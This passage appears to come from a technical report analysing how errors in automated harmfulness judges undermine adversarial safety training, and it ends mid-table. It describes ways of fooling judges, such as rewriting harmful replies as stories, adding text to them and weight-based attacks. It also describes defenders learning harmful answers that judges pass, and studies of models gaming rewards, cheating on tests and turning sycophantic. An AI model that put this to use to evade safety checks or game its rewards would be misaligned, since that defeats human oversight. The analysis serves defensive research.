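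The "every possible pair" requirement is hard to meet with a harmfulness judge. Tuyls and colleagues could reduce *e* by collecting more games, because their errors came from small samples. More rounds of Self-RedTeam don't reduce the judge's error, because the same judge scores them.

If the judge answers only yes or no and always gives the same text the same verdict, a single mistake makes the bound useless. With a payoff of −1 for a flagged reply and 0 for any other, one wrong verdict gives *e* = 1 and a bound of 2. Payoffs in this game run only from −1 to 0, so no player could gain more than 1. The bound therefore holds for every pair of policies, including those in which the defender always complies, so it is no evidence of safety.

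A graded judge can do better. Safety Self-Play converts a score from 1 to 5 into a reward between 0 and 1, so a judge that was never off by more than one point would have an *e* of 0.25. Neither player could then gain more than 0.5, which is half of the full range. Even this bound requires showing that the judge never gives a dangerous answer a 1 or a 2 when it deserves a 5.

For the game about harm alone, the reasoning behind the equilibrium theorem gives a tighter limit. Let *f* be the highest rate at which the judge flags refusals of any prompt. By the same two switches as in the theorem's proof, no prompt can have a judged harm rate above *f* at equilibrium. Putting *f* in place of *v* in the earlier bound on true harm gives

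$$H(x) \le f + M(x).$$

Unlike *e*, this limit does not depend on mistakes on texts that the defender never writes. A judge that flags 5% of refusals would add at most 5 percentage points, but no such limit applies to its misses.

### Why average accuracy is not enough

A test set can measure a judge's average error, but the average can't replace the largest error. Two judges could both flag 10% of the harmless replies in the test set and miss 20% of the harmful ones, yet have different largest errors.

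Suppose one judge errs at random and a second gives each text the same verdict every time. The second judge misses every harmful reply that includes warnings, a fifth of the harmful test replies, and catches the rest. It also wrongly flags some harmless texts, but never refusals. The defender earns 0.1 for a harmful answer's usefulness and loses 1 for each flag.

| | Judge that errs at random | Judge that always passes harm with warnings |
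|---|---|---|
| Harmful test replies missed | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of flagging a harmful reply without warnings | 80% | 100% |
| Chance of flagging a harmful reply with warnings | 80% | 0% |
| Average payoff for a harmful reply with warnings | 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.7 | 0.1 |
| Average payoff for a refusal | −0.1 | 0 |

The defender does best to refuse against the random judge, but to write the harmful reply with added warnings against the other judge. A perfect judge would have given that reply 0.1 − 1 = −0.9 and a refusal 0. The difference, 0.9, is the defender's *regret*, the true payoff it loses by not taking the best available action.

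If replies with warnings, which the judge misses, were only one in 10,000 of the test set and the judge made no other mistakes, its accuracy would be 99.99%. The payoffs in the right-hand column would not change, and the regret would still be 0.9.

The average fails because the test set and the trained defender contain different texts in different proportions. Let *D*(*y*) be the share of the test set made up of text *y*, and π(*y*) the share of the defender's replies. Then

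$$\text{error on the defender's replies} \;\le\; \max_y \frac{\pi(y)}{D(y)} \times \text{error on the test set}.$$

If the defender always writes a text that makes up one in 10,000 of the test set, the ratio is 10,000, and a judge with a test error of 0.01% could be wrong on every reply. If training kept the ratio below 10 for every text, the same judge would be wrong on at most 0.1% of the defender's replies. Test accuracy therefore limits the judge's error when the defender still writes much as the test models did, but this limit weakens as training changes what the defender writes.

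Gupta and Joshi say that earlier reinforcement learning theory has a similar result: wrong rewards in only a few states can cause nearly the worst possible regret.

Accuracy is still a rough guide. In one surveyed study, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate left a model worse than before, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. But in another, a verifier far more accurate on test data than a rule-based checker raised the trained model's score by only 0.8 points when it supplied the reward.

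### Do theories of noisy verifiers assume random error?

Rad and colleagues let the error rates change during training, but assume that at any moment the rates depend only on whether the answer is good or bad. Cai and colleagues make the same assumption and point out that real verifiers violate it, for example when a stock phrase makes a wrong answer more likely to pass. Gupta and Joshi found no theory of exploitable errors, which a model can learn to trigger for reward, comparable to the theory of random errors. They also report that nobody has tested Cai and colleagues' corrections against exploitable errors.

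Cai and colleagues tested a milder departure from random errors. Their simulated verifier accepted 20% of wrong answers, and it rejected 5% of right answers in some formats but 45% in others, such as decimals. The two rates add up to at most 0.65 in any format, so the formula predicts slower learning, but uncorrected training lowered average accuracy on six maths benchmarks from 20.3% to 17.6%. With the corrections, training raised it to between 31% and 32%. The corrections assume constant error rates, but they still worked here, where the rates varied moderately with format.

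This test flipped some verdicts based on a hash, an arbitrary-looking number calculated from the text of the problem and the answer. The same answer to the same problem always got the same verdict, but changing one word could reverse it. Apart from format, the model had no pattern to learn.

The equilibrium theorem covers every policy the defender could have, including one that gives exactly the harmful reply that the hash lets through, so any repeated miss is a gap in the guarantee. Training, however, will lead a model to the missed text only if similar texts also get through, or if the model already tends to write it.

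In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic problems with a verifier that accepted wrong answers containing the word "python", and varied how often this error occurred. When the word always worked, training collapsed. When it worked 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. At 50%, a wrong answer containing the word earned half a point on average, compared with a full point for a correct one, and the models stopped exploiting the error and learned almost normally. Judges whose verdicts vary from run to run may therefore be harder to exploit, provided the variation affects the texts they usually miss.

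Errors in real verifiers can repeat without doing much harm on average. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Zhang studied a set of programming problems with about three tests each. A wrong program that passes these tests once will pass them every time. One group of models trained on these tests, and another trained on about a hundred extra tests per problem. After 400 training steps, the second group scored only 0.2 percentage points higher on new problems.

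Zhang found that nearly half of the wrongly accepted programs had real bugs, and the rest reflected quirks of the tests. The share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow during training, so they seem to have been mistakes the models already made rather than a trick they learned.

These results are only mildly reassuring about jailbreaks. The models were small, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and were trained only briefly. The main result is also an average over problems, while the equilibrium guarantee covers every prompt. The wrongly accepted programs were concentrated in certain problems, which Zhang could largely identify before training. Someone who wants a harmful answer can look for prompts where a defender has a similar weakness and keep using them.

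A harmfulness classifier is closer to Zhang's tests than to a coin toss. If its weights are fixed and it always returns its most probable label, it gives the same prompt and reply the same verdict every time. Its chance of error on any one text is therefore either 0 or 1, and rates such as *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.2 are only averages over a test set. A judge that samples its verdicts also makes some random errors, but its chance of a miss can still be much higher on one text than on another.

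Resubmitting a harmful reply that the judge has passed shows whether the error was random or systematic. A judge that misses 20% of harmful replies at random would flag the reply in about 80 of 100 resubmissions, and a majority vote over repeated runs would remove most of its errors. A fixed classifier would pass the reply all 100 times. Because its errors are mostly systematic in this sense, the formula for random error gives no assurance about a defender trained against it.

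## How often do judges err on adversarial text?

Researchers count a judge's errors by comparing its verdicts with human labels on the same replies, and they usually report two rates. *Precision* is the share of flagged replies that are harmful, so false alarms lower it. *Recall* is the share of harmful replies that the judge flags, so misses lower it. If a judge flags 100 replies, 80 of them harmful, and passes another 80 harmful ones, its precision is 80% and its recall is 50%.

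Recall matters more for the equilibrium guarantee, because misses are the only harm that can remain at equilibrium.

### Four judges on the same replies

In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) ran four judges on 596 replies from the validation set of HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. The replies came from many models under many kinds of attack. Three annotators had labelled each reply, and Gao took the majority label as correct. One judge was HarmBench's own classifier, which was fine-tuned for this task. The other three were small general-purpose chat models, which Gao gave a short rubric and asked for a yes or no answer.

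| Judge | Precision | Recall | Attack success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

The last column follows from Gao's counts, which imply that 270 of the 596 replies, or 45%, were harmful. A developer who relied on Qwen2.5-3B would conclude that the models had resisted 97% of the attacks. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) reports a similar problem with Garak, a widely used tool for finding weaknesses in language models. Garak's vulnerability scores varied by up to 33% in either direction, depending on the evaluator.

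The HarmBench classifier missed about 7 of the 270 harmful replies and wrongly flagged about 52 of the 326 harmless ones. The benchmark's developers built this validation set to test the classifier, which gave it an advantage. Gao did not tune the prompts for the chat models, so better wording might raise their recall.

Gao recommends multiplying a reported attack success rate by the judge's precision. For the HarmBench classifier this gives 44%, close to the true 45%. For Phi-3.5-mini it gives 29%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 36%. The earlier identity for true harm explains the difference. Multiplying by precision removes the false alarms and nothing else:

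$$J \times \text{precision} = J - F, \qquad \text{so} \qquad H = J \times \text{precision} + M.$$

The corrected rate is too low by exactly the miss rate *M*, which was about 1% of all replies for the HarmBench classifier and 16% for Phi-3.5-mini. At an exact equilibrium with fixed replies, *J* is zero, so the corrected rate is zero too, no matter how many harmful replies the judge passes.

Precision also depends on the share of replies that are harmful. Suppose a judge flags 97.4% of harmful replies and 16% of harmless ones, as the HarmBench classifier did here. Its precision is about 83% when 45% of the replies are harmful, but only 24% when 5% are. A defender that becomes safer therefore lowers the judge's precision even if the judge's error rates stay the same. Developers who measure precision before training can't use it to correct a success rate measured afterwards.

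### An audit of 6,642 flagged replies

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, collected many more labels. They took 100 requests from HarmBench and used five attacks on four models: Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma and Qwen3-32B. The attacks differ in how much they rely on a judge:

- Direct prompting sends the harmful request unchanged, several times over.
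- PAIR uses a second language model to keep rewriting the request.
- GCG searches for a string of characters that makes the model more likely to comply.
- GCG-REINFORCE runs the same kind of search but uses a judge's scores as feedback.
- Best-of-N tries up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of a request and keeps the reply that a judge rates most harmful.

Schwinn and colleagues first scored every reply with the StrongREJECT judge, another fine-tuned model, and had humans label only the replies it flagged. They labelled 2,370 replies themselves and paid outside labellers for 4,272 more, 6,642 in total (one passage gives the total as 6,442). The labellers used a scale from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers reviewed 90 of the outside labels and agreed with 95% of them on whether the reply was harmful. A reply counted as harmful if it was an attempt to comply,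 even if its instructions would fail in practice, so these labels don't directly measure danger.

Almost four in five of the replies that StrongREJECT flagged were harmless. The paper describes 1,437 of them as harmful and 5,205 as harmless, but it swaps the percentages, printing 78% beside the first number and 22% beside the second. The harmful share cannot be 78%, because the paper also says that the number of replies falls as the score rises from 1 to 5. The top three levels, which count as harmful, can therefore hold at most 60% of the replies.

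The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these replies. They chose the replies so that half of those from each pairing of model and attack were harmful, so guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Accuracy | Accuracy where the other three judges were all wrong |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 59% | 30% |
| JailJudge | 56% | 18% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 54% | 17% |
| Aegis-Guard | 51% | 23% |

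The four accuracies average 55%. Elsewhere the paper gives the average as 57% in the text and 53% in a caption, but all three averages are only slightly better than guessing.

Judges' accuracy depended on the combination of attack and target model. On direct prompting, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of the replies from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of the larger Gemma's replies to the same requests. Replies from the smaller models were slightly harder to judge on average.

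A different cut-off between "harmful" and "harmless" would not have helped much. *AUROC* tests this by measuring the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen harmful reply higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 0.5 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect judge. On replies from Llama-3.1-8B, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 under GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 under GCG.

On a balanced set, these accuracies can be converted into the multiplier from the formula for random error, 1 − *a* − *b*, where *a* and *b* are again the judge's error rates on harmless and harmful replies. Accuracy equals 1 − (*a* + *b*)/2, so the multiplier is twice the accuracy minus 1. An accuracy of 55% gives a multiplier of 0.1, a tenth of a perfect judge's. At 45% the multiplier is −0.1, so a defender trained only on such replies would on average get a higher reward for harmful ones than for harmless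 ones.

Training uses a broader mix of replies than the audit, including many plain refusals that a judge can easily mark as safe. The StrongREJECT filter removed most of those refusals from the audit, which may help explain why the HarmBench classifier was right on 90% of Gao's replies but only 59% of the audit's. The audit doesn't separate the effect of the filter from that of the attacks, so its "coin flip" describes a judge's accuracy on replies that another judge has already flagged, not over a whole training run.

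### What the labels leave out

The annotators saw only flagged replies, so the audit cannot measure how many harmful replies StrongREJECT missed. Suppose the judge flags 500 of 10,000 replies, and annotators find that 110 of the 500 are harmful. Nobody labels the other 9,500. If 1% of those are harmful, the judge has missed 95 replies and the true harm rate is about 2%. If 5% are harmful, it has missed 475 and the true rate is almost 6%. In both cases, the measured precision would be 22% and the corrected success rate would be 1.1%.

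Schwinn and colleagues did not have annotators label the replies the judge passed, to save money. Most attack attempts end in a refusal or an irrelevant answer, so annotators would have spent most of their time confirming that harmless replies were harmless. This was sensible for a study of inflated attack success rates, but the equilibrium guarantee depends on the unlabelled replies, because every reply from a defender at an exact equilibrium would be among them.

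Half of the replies used to test the other four judges are harmful, and the judges mark some of these as safe. But StrongREJECT caught all of these harmful replies, so if judges tend to miss the same replies, the test set leaves out the hardest cases.

### How false alarms inflate Best-of-N

Best-of-N gives a judge thousands of chances to raise a false alarm. Evaluators usually count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of its replies. If the judge wrongly flags each harmless reply with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm in *N* harmless replies is

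$$1 - (1-q)^N.$$

A judge with a false alarm rate of 0.01% that checks 10,000 harmless replies has a 63% chance of flagging at least one and declaring the attack a success. At a rate of 0.1%, a false alarm is almost certain.

In Schwinn and colleagues' main example, Best-of-N has the highest reported success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after they multiply each rate by the judge's precision for that attack. Much of its apparent strength there came from the judge's false alarms, so a researcher who trusted the uncorrected ranking would have put effort into defending against the wrong attack.

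The correction is rough, though, because an annotator checks only one reply, and another of the 10,000 may be harmful even if that one is harmless. The researchers therefore recommend collecting several flagged replies for each request. If the judge's precision is 22%, meaning that 22% of flagged replies are harmful, the chance that at least one of ten is harmful is 92%, as long as the errors are independent. If the judge keeps making the same mistake on replies to one request, extra replies help much less.

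Schwinn and colleagues also checked whether replies became more harmful as an attack's search went on. They found no clear rise in the human ratings, and the judges did not become more accurate. Restricting the sample to flagged replies may have hidden some of the attack's progress, because it removes many of the refusals that an attack starts from.

### Do different judges make the same mistakes?

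When the other three judges were all wrong, the fourth was right only 17% to 30% of the time, well below its overall accuracy. Schwinn and colleagues conclude that the judges share systematic failures, but we would expect the same result if the judges simply flagged too much.

Suppose four judges each flag 90% of the harmful replies in the test set and 80% of the harmless ones, which makes each judge 55% accurate, and their errors are otherwise independent. Any three of them will all be wrong on 51% of the harmless replies but on only 0.1% of the harmful ones. The replies that all three misjudge are therefore almost all harmless, and the fourth judge will be right on about 20% of them. This is within the measured range, even though these hypothetical judges have no shared weakness for any particular text.

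The researchers also measured agreement directly. If a share *p* of the judges calls a reply harmful, their concordance score is

$$S = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

With four judges, concordance is 1 when they all agree, 0.19 when they split three to one and 0 when they split evenly. On several of the 100 requests, average concordance was close to 1 while accuracy was low. General over-flagging could also produce this result, but whatever the cause, agreement between judges is poor evidence that they are right.

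Knowing whether judges miss the same *harmful* replies would be more useful for the equilibrium guarantee. Studies of writing style give some evidence that they do.

### Misses that depend on style

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) changed the style of replies without changing how harmful they were. They had a language model rewrite 50 harmful and 50 harmless replies, already labelled by humans, as bullet points, formal news and stories. An annotator who had not seen the original labels agreed with them on at least 99% of the rewrites in every style.

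The table shows the share of harmful replies that each judge missed. WildGuard is the classifier that sets most of the rewards in Self-RedTeam.

| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |

Three of the four judges missed more harmful replies when the replies were written as stories. WildGuard's misses rose from one in 50 to six in 50. (The paper's text gives the increase as 0.12, but that is the new miss rate; the increase is 0.10.) A difference of five replies could be partly due to chance. The HarmBench classifier's increase, from 6 misses to 18, is harder to explain by chance.

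WildGuard's overall accuracy fell only from 93% to 91%, because it also raised fewer false alarms on the stories. A developer who tracked accuracy alone could overlook the sixfold rise in misses. Stories are common in this kind of training because attackers often disguise requests as fiction and the defender's answers tend to take the same form.

General chat models can have more trouble with fiction. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, combined 100 harmful requests with nine published styles of attack and collected 900 replies from each of several target models. Eight automated graders labeled the same replies as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish. Bin Safi used one grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as a reference but did not treat its labels as the truth.

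The reference labelled 128 of 900 replies from Gemma-3-12B as compliance. A small grader, Llama-3.1-8B, labelled none of the 900 as compliance. It classed 96 of the 128 as evasion and 32 as refusal. If this grader had supplied the verdicts in the equilibrium theorem, with harm defined as compliance, Gemma would have counted as safe on all 900 prompts without any training.

The two graders still agreed on 78% of the replies. Most of the replies were plain refusals, and a grader that labeled every reply a refusal would have agreed with the reference on 72%. A grader can therefore reach high agreement on a set like this while missing every harmful reply.

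The losses were largest for certain styles. The figures below show how many replies from two target models the reference labelled compliant, and how many of those each grader also labelled compliant.

| Style of attack | Reference | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.3-70B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 41 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 37 |
| Past tense | 108 | 3 | 0 | 73 | 107 |
| Example answers | 30 | 0 | 8 | 24 | 30 |

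Bin Safi's rubric describes evasion as drifting into fiction, a general overview or disclaimers without giving harmful detail. The small graders seem to have matched replies to this description by their style, overlooking the harmful detail they contained. Mistral-7B, from a fourth company, failed in the same way, labeling as compliant only 2 of the 280 replies that the reference had labeled compliant on these two sets. This is better evidence of shared misses than the Coin Flip result, because the reference had found compliance in these replies.

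The small graders' errors were mostly systematic. When Bin Safi sampled three verdicts per reply and took the majority, the number of replies each small grader labeled compliant changed by at most three. The reference grader varied more. Its three verdicts split on about 10% to 12% of the replies, although these disagreements largely cancelled out in its totals.

The reference itself may have missed some harm. Human annotators judged whether the model had given the person what they requested, and they put compliance at 27% and 28% for the two target models. The reference put it at 17% and 15% on the same replies. The human samples were small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 28% estimate runs from 19% to 41%. Bin Safi did not test fine-tuned safety classifiers, so these failures cannot be assumed to apply to WildGuard. They are more relevant to games like Safety Self-Play, whose judge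 is also a prompted language model, though it uses a five-point scale instead of four classes.

### Misses that someone sets out to cause

Eiras and colleagues also tried three alterations that, unlike style changes, were meant to fool a judge. Each added material to a reply and left the harmful content in place. Under two of the three, WildGuard missed all 50 harmful replies. The other judges' highest miss rates across the three were 24% for the HarmBench classifier, 28% for Llama Guard 3 and 90% for ShieldGemma. A stronger version of one alteration raised the HarmBench classifier's miss rate to 94%.

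Before the alterations, WildGuard was the most accurate of the four judges, at 93%, while the HarmBench classifier scored 83%. Choosing the judge with the best validation score would therefore have meant choosing WildGuard, which these alterations fooled the most.

Gao ran similar tests on replies that the judges had correctly flagged, again keeping the harmful text word for word. At least one of four simple alterations reversed the verdict on 57% of these replies for Phi-3.5-mini, 83% for Qwen2.5-7B and 100% for Qwen2.5-3B. The two Qwen figures come from only 47 and 16 replies, respectively, because those models had flagged so few. The figure for the HarmBench classifier was 3.4%.

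The classifier did much worse against an attack that used its internal weights. Gao took 30 harmful replies that the classifier had flagged with confidence and reversed 21 of the verdicts (70%, 95% confidence interval 54% to 86%). The search was short for this kind of attack, so a longer one would probably have reversed more.

Two annotators then checked 80 of the altered replies to see whether they were still harmful. They agreed on 75, and after a review of the other five, all 80 still counted as harmful. In two of those five cases, the added text had misled one of the annotators as well.

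The 70% figure shows that some texts the judge passes lie very close to texts it flags with confidence. It is not evidence of what a defender would learn in training, because the defender is trained only on rewards, without access to the judge's weights.

### Why a validation score does not carry over to a trained defender

Schwinn and colleagues identify three differences between a typical validation set and an adversarial test. Attacks distort the model's replies, each model has its own way of writing, and some subjects are harder to judge than others. Propaganda, for instance, can be subtler than a description of violence. They show the effect of subject by keeping only the 41 requests the judges assessed most accurately, which raises average accuracy to 70%. Some of that gain is automatic because they selected the requests for high judge accuracy.

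The judge may also apply a different standard from the one the developers intend. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*. They found that the judges could learn from new information but mostly kept their earlier assessments when the context or the definition of safety conflicted with them. A judge given new written rules may therefore not follow them, and its score under the old rules doesn't show whether it will.

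Training against the judge adds another problem, because it removes the harmful replies that the judge can detect. If a judge has the HarmBench classifier's recall of 97.4% and a defender initially gives 1,000 harmful replies, the judge flags 974 and misses 26. If training then replaces 99% of the flagged replies with refusals and leaves the missed ones unchanged, about 10 flagged and 26 missed replies remain.

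| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies the judge flags | 974 | 10 |
| Harmful replies the judge misses | 26 | 26 |
| Judge's recall | 97.4% | 28% |

The defender now gives 36 harmful replies, down from 1,000. But the judge now catches only 28% of them, although its weights and validation score have not changed. Judged harm has fallen by 99% and true harm by 96%, so the judge's count understates the remaining harm by a factor of more than three.

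This happens even if the defender learns nothing new about the judge. In practice, the number of misses could fall, because a model that learns to refuse one request often refuses similar ones. It could also rise if training rewards the defender for producing the kinds of harmful text that the judge passes.

None of these audits measured whether adversarially training a model raises or lowers the judge's error rate. Eiras and colleagues used existing sets of replies, as did Gao, and Bin Safi used models as their developers released them. Schwinn and colleagues list the lack of adversarially trained models as a limitation, and they expect that some defences could make judging even harder. One of these defences, Circuit Breakers, trains a model to produce incoherent text when it meets unsafe content, which is unlike the replies that judges normally learn from.

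## Can the defender learn harmful answers that the judge passes?

Training can teach a defender to write harmful answers if the judge passes them and they earn more than a refusal. In Self-RedTeam, the judge has to make more than one mistake for this to happen. Suppose the attacker sends a truly harmful prompt, such as a request for a phishing email wrapped in a story, and r_harm and r_refusal are both 1. The defender's payoffs are then:

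| Judge's mistakes | Refusal | Harmless answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| Passes the harmful answer | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes the prompt for benign | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| Takes the prompt for benign and passes the harmful answer | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| Passes the harmful answer and takes it for a refusal | +2 | 0 | +2 |

If the judge's only mistake is to pass the phishing email, the defender gains 1 for seeming harmless and loses 1 for not refusing a prompt that the judge labelled harmful. The email therefore earns 0, while refusing earns 2. If the judge also mislabels the prompt as benign, the email earns +2, the highest possible payoff, and refusing earns 0. Changing the weights doesn't remove the email's advantage in this second case, which is always twice r_refusal.

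The case in the last row can occur even when the judge is right about the prompt. If the defender writes an email with warnings attached and the judge mistakes it for a refusal, the defender gets the same reward as for a real refusal.

A harmless answer also earns +2 when the judge classifies the prompt as benign, so the payoffs don't favour harmful answers over harmless ones. The mix of the two depends on the starting model. If that model writes nine usable phishing emails for every harmless reply to this prompt, the payoffs don't change that ratio.

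### Why the attacker does not expose the miss

Because the game is zero-sum, the defender's +2 is a −2 for the attacker. The disguise worked and the defender wrote the email, but the attacker gets the same payoff as if the defender had refused an obvious request. It also loses the bonus for keeping the seed's classification, since the seed was harmful and the judge classified the rewritten prompt as benign. Training makes low-scoring prompts rarer, so the attacker learns to avoid the prompts that would expose the judge's mistake, whereas a human tester who obtained a working phishing email would report it.

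The same thing happens at equilibrium. The attacker has no reason to send a prompt when the defender's harmful answer passes the judge and scores above zero, just as the attacker in the earlier example never asked about stains. The defender can keep giving that answer without losing a round.

The attacker's avoidance also helps, because it gives the defender fewer chances to be rewarded for harmful answers that the judge misses. But half of the harmful seeds reach the defender unchanged, whatever the attacker has learned.

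Attackers learn to exploit judge errors that raise their reward. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) reports that an attacker rewarded only by the judge's score can draw out replies that score highly but have drifted from the original harmful request. A harmful answer that the judge passes, however, raises only the defender's reward.

### How a penalty for drifting limits the damage

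Self-RedTeam's penalty for moving away from the starting model is based on the *KL divergence*, which compares the probabilities that two policies give to the same replies. Write π₀ for the starting policy, π for the trained one and *r*(*y*) for the payoff of reply *y*. For a given prompt, training tries to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

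where β is again the weight on the penalty. At the best policy, *r*(*y*) − β log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) must be the same for every reply. If one reply had a higher value than another, moving a little probability to it would raise the total. Solving for π gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the starting model refuses a harmful prompt 89.9% of the time. In 10% of cases it gives a harmful answer that the judge flags, and in 0.1% it gives a harmful answer that the judge misses. On the equilibrium theorem's scale, a refusal scores 0 and a flagged answer scores −1. Suppose also that the missed answer scores +0.5, because the judge rates it as safe and fairly useful.

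| | Refuses | Flagged harmful answer | Missed harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 89.9% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Best policy, β = 0.2 | 98.6% | 0.07% | 1.3% |
| Best policy, β = 0.1 | 85.8% | under 0.001% | 14.2% |
| Best policy, β = 0.05 | 3.9% | under 0.001% | 96.1% |

Judged harm falls almost to zero with all three penalties. True harm starts at 10.1% and falls to 1.4% with the strongest penalty, but rises to 14.2% and 96.1% with the two weaker ones. A developer who saw only the judge's verdicts would think all three runs had succeeded.

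The missed answer becomes as likely as a refusal when

$$\beta = \frac{r(\text{missed}) - r(\text{refusal})}{\log\big(\pi_0(\text{refusal})/\pi_0(\text{missed})\big)},$$

which is about 0.074 here. If the starting model gave the missed answer one time in a million instead of one in a thousand, the threshold would fall only to 0.036. Making a miss a thousand times rarer therefore offers about as much protection as doubling the penalty, provided that training finds the miss at all.

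The example depends on the missed answer earning more than a refusal. If both earned 0, the missed answer's share would rise only from 0.1% to 0.11%, because it would take over part of the flagged answers' probability.

It also assumes that training reaches the best policy. Liu and colleagues set β to 0.01, which would make the missed answer almost certain in this example, but their runs stop after 200 steps and use each prompt only once. If the defender answered all 13,000 harmful seeds and gave a missed answer 0.1% of the time, it would produce about 13 in the whole run. At a rate of one in a million, it would probably produce none.

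Thirteen rewarded answers to different prompts would matter only if they shared a feature that the model could repeat, such as being written as a story, which several judges handle badly.

### Reward-model overoptimisation

Researchers have studied the same problem for longer in ordinary chat training, where a reward model predicts which replies people will prefer. If a policy trains against an imperfect reward model for long enough, its score keeps rising while the quality of its replies levels off or falls, which is called *overoptimisation*. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a "gold" reward model in place of human labellers, trained a second reward model, the proxy, on its labels, and compared the two models' scores as a policy learned from the proxy.

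Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For reinforcement learning, they found that the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(c_1 - c_2 \log d),$$

where the constants *c*₁ and *c*₂ depend on the proxy's size and training data. This curve rises, peaks and then falls. It returns to its starting level when *d* is about 2.7 times its value at the peak, or the KL divergence about 7.4 times. A policy trained that far has lost all its real improvement while its proxy score has continued to rise.

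Later work found similar patterns in other kinds of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same formula to methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes a new formula that explains 97% to 99% of the variation in tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes a result for best-of-*n* sampling, which draws several replies and keeps the highest-scoring one. The result is that the rise and later decline is inevitable for a broad class of such methods.

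A KL penalty can keep a policy from moving too far. But in the experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, it raised the proxy score at a given distance from the starting policy without measurably raising the gold score.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared training with and without the penalty. Llama-3.1-8B's sycophancy, the tendency to drop a correct answer when the user disagrees, rose from 34.1% to 67.6% without the penalty and to 53.8% with it. The penalty lowered the model's helpfulness score from 79.2 to 70.1. On programming tasks, the model cheated on visible tests 3.8% of the time before training, 56.9% after training without the penalty and 43.7% with it.

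These studies show that optimisation finds errors in many kinds of reward model, but they are weak evidence about jailbreaks. Most measure general quality, often with another model's scores, and a model can't score well for helpfulness by refusing everything.

### Training against a model that checks answers

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small language models on school maths problems. A second language model, the judge, saw each problem and the proposed solution but not the correct answer, and rewarded solutions it classified as correct. Training used no KL penalty. The figures below are for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and three Qwen2.5 judges.

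| Judge's size | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Accuracy on new problems, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 56% | 98% | 61% → 43% |
| 3 billion | 36% | 78% | 61% → 59% |
| 7 billion | 22% | 54% | 61% → 61% |

The larger judges were harder to fool, but even the largest was accepting more than half of the wrong answers by the end. Many of these were fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. In one, every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31.

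Wang repeated the training with rewards based on the correct answers. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy then rose by 5.4 percentage points, so its earlier failure to improve was due to the judge. A 0.5-billion-parameter model showed no clear gain even with correct rewards, so its flat accuracy under the judges is not good evidence that it exploited them.

The share of wrong answers accepted also rose quickly. It took about 13 to 49 steps, depending on the pairing of model and judge, to move 30% of the way from its starting level to 100%. Self-RedTeam's step counts aren't directly comparable, because its learning rate starts at a sixth of Wang's and it has a KL penalty. The maths model also has no equivalent of the defender's option to refuse a harmful request, so it has to solve the problem or get the judge to accept a wrong answer.

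### Training against a safety judge

Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence on safety. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, they trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B against automated safety judges, using a fixed pool of 12,000 prompts, 40% of them harmful, so no attacker learned alongside the defender.

Their main judge was Jev, a commercial classifier that returns the probability *p* that a reply is harmful. In most runs, the reward on a harmful prompt was 1 − *p*. In two Llama runs, it was 1 if *p* was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Two more Llama runs used WildGuard's probabilities instead of Jev's.

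Two other judges, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b, were used to check for harmful replies that the training judge had passed with high confidence. These two judges had no effect on the rewards. The table compares the first 50 steps of the main Llama runs with steps 150 to 299. Its figures are shares of all replies to harmful prompts.

| Reward | All harm, by Qwen3Guard | Missed harm, by Qwen3Guard | Missed harm, by gpt-oss |
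|---|---|---|---|
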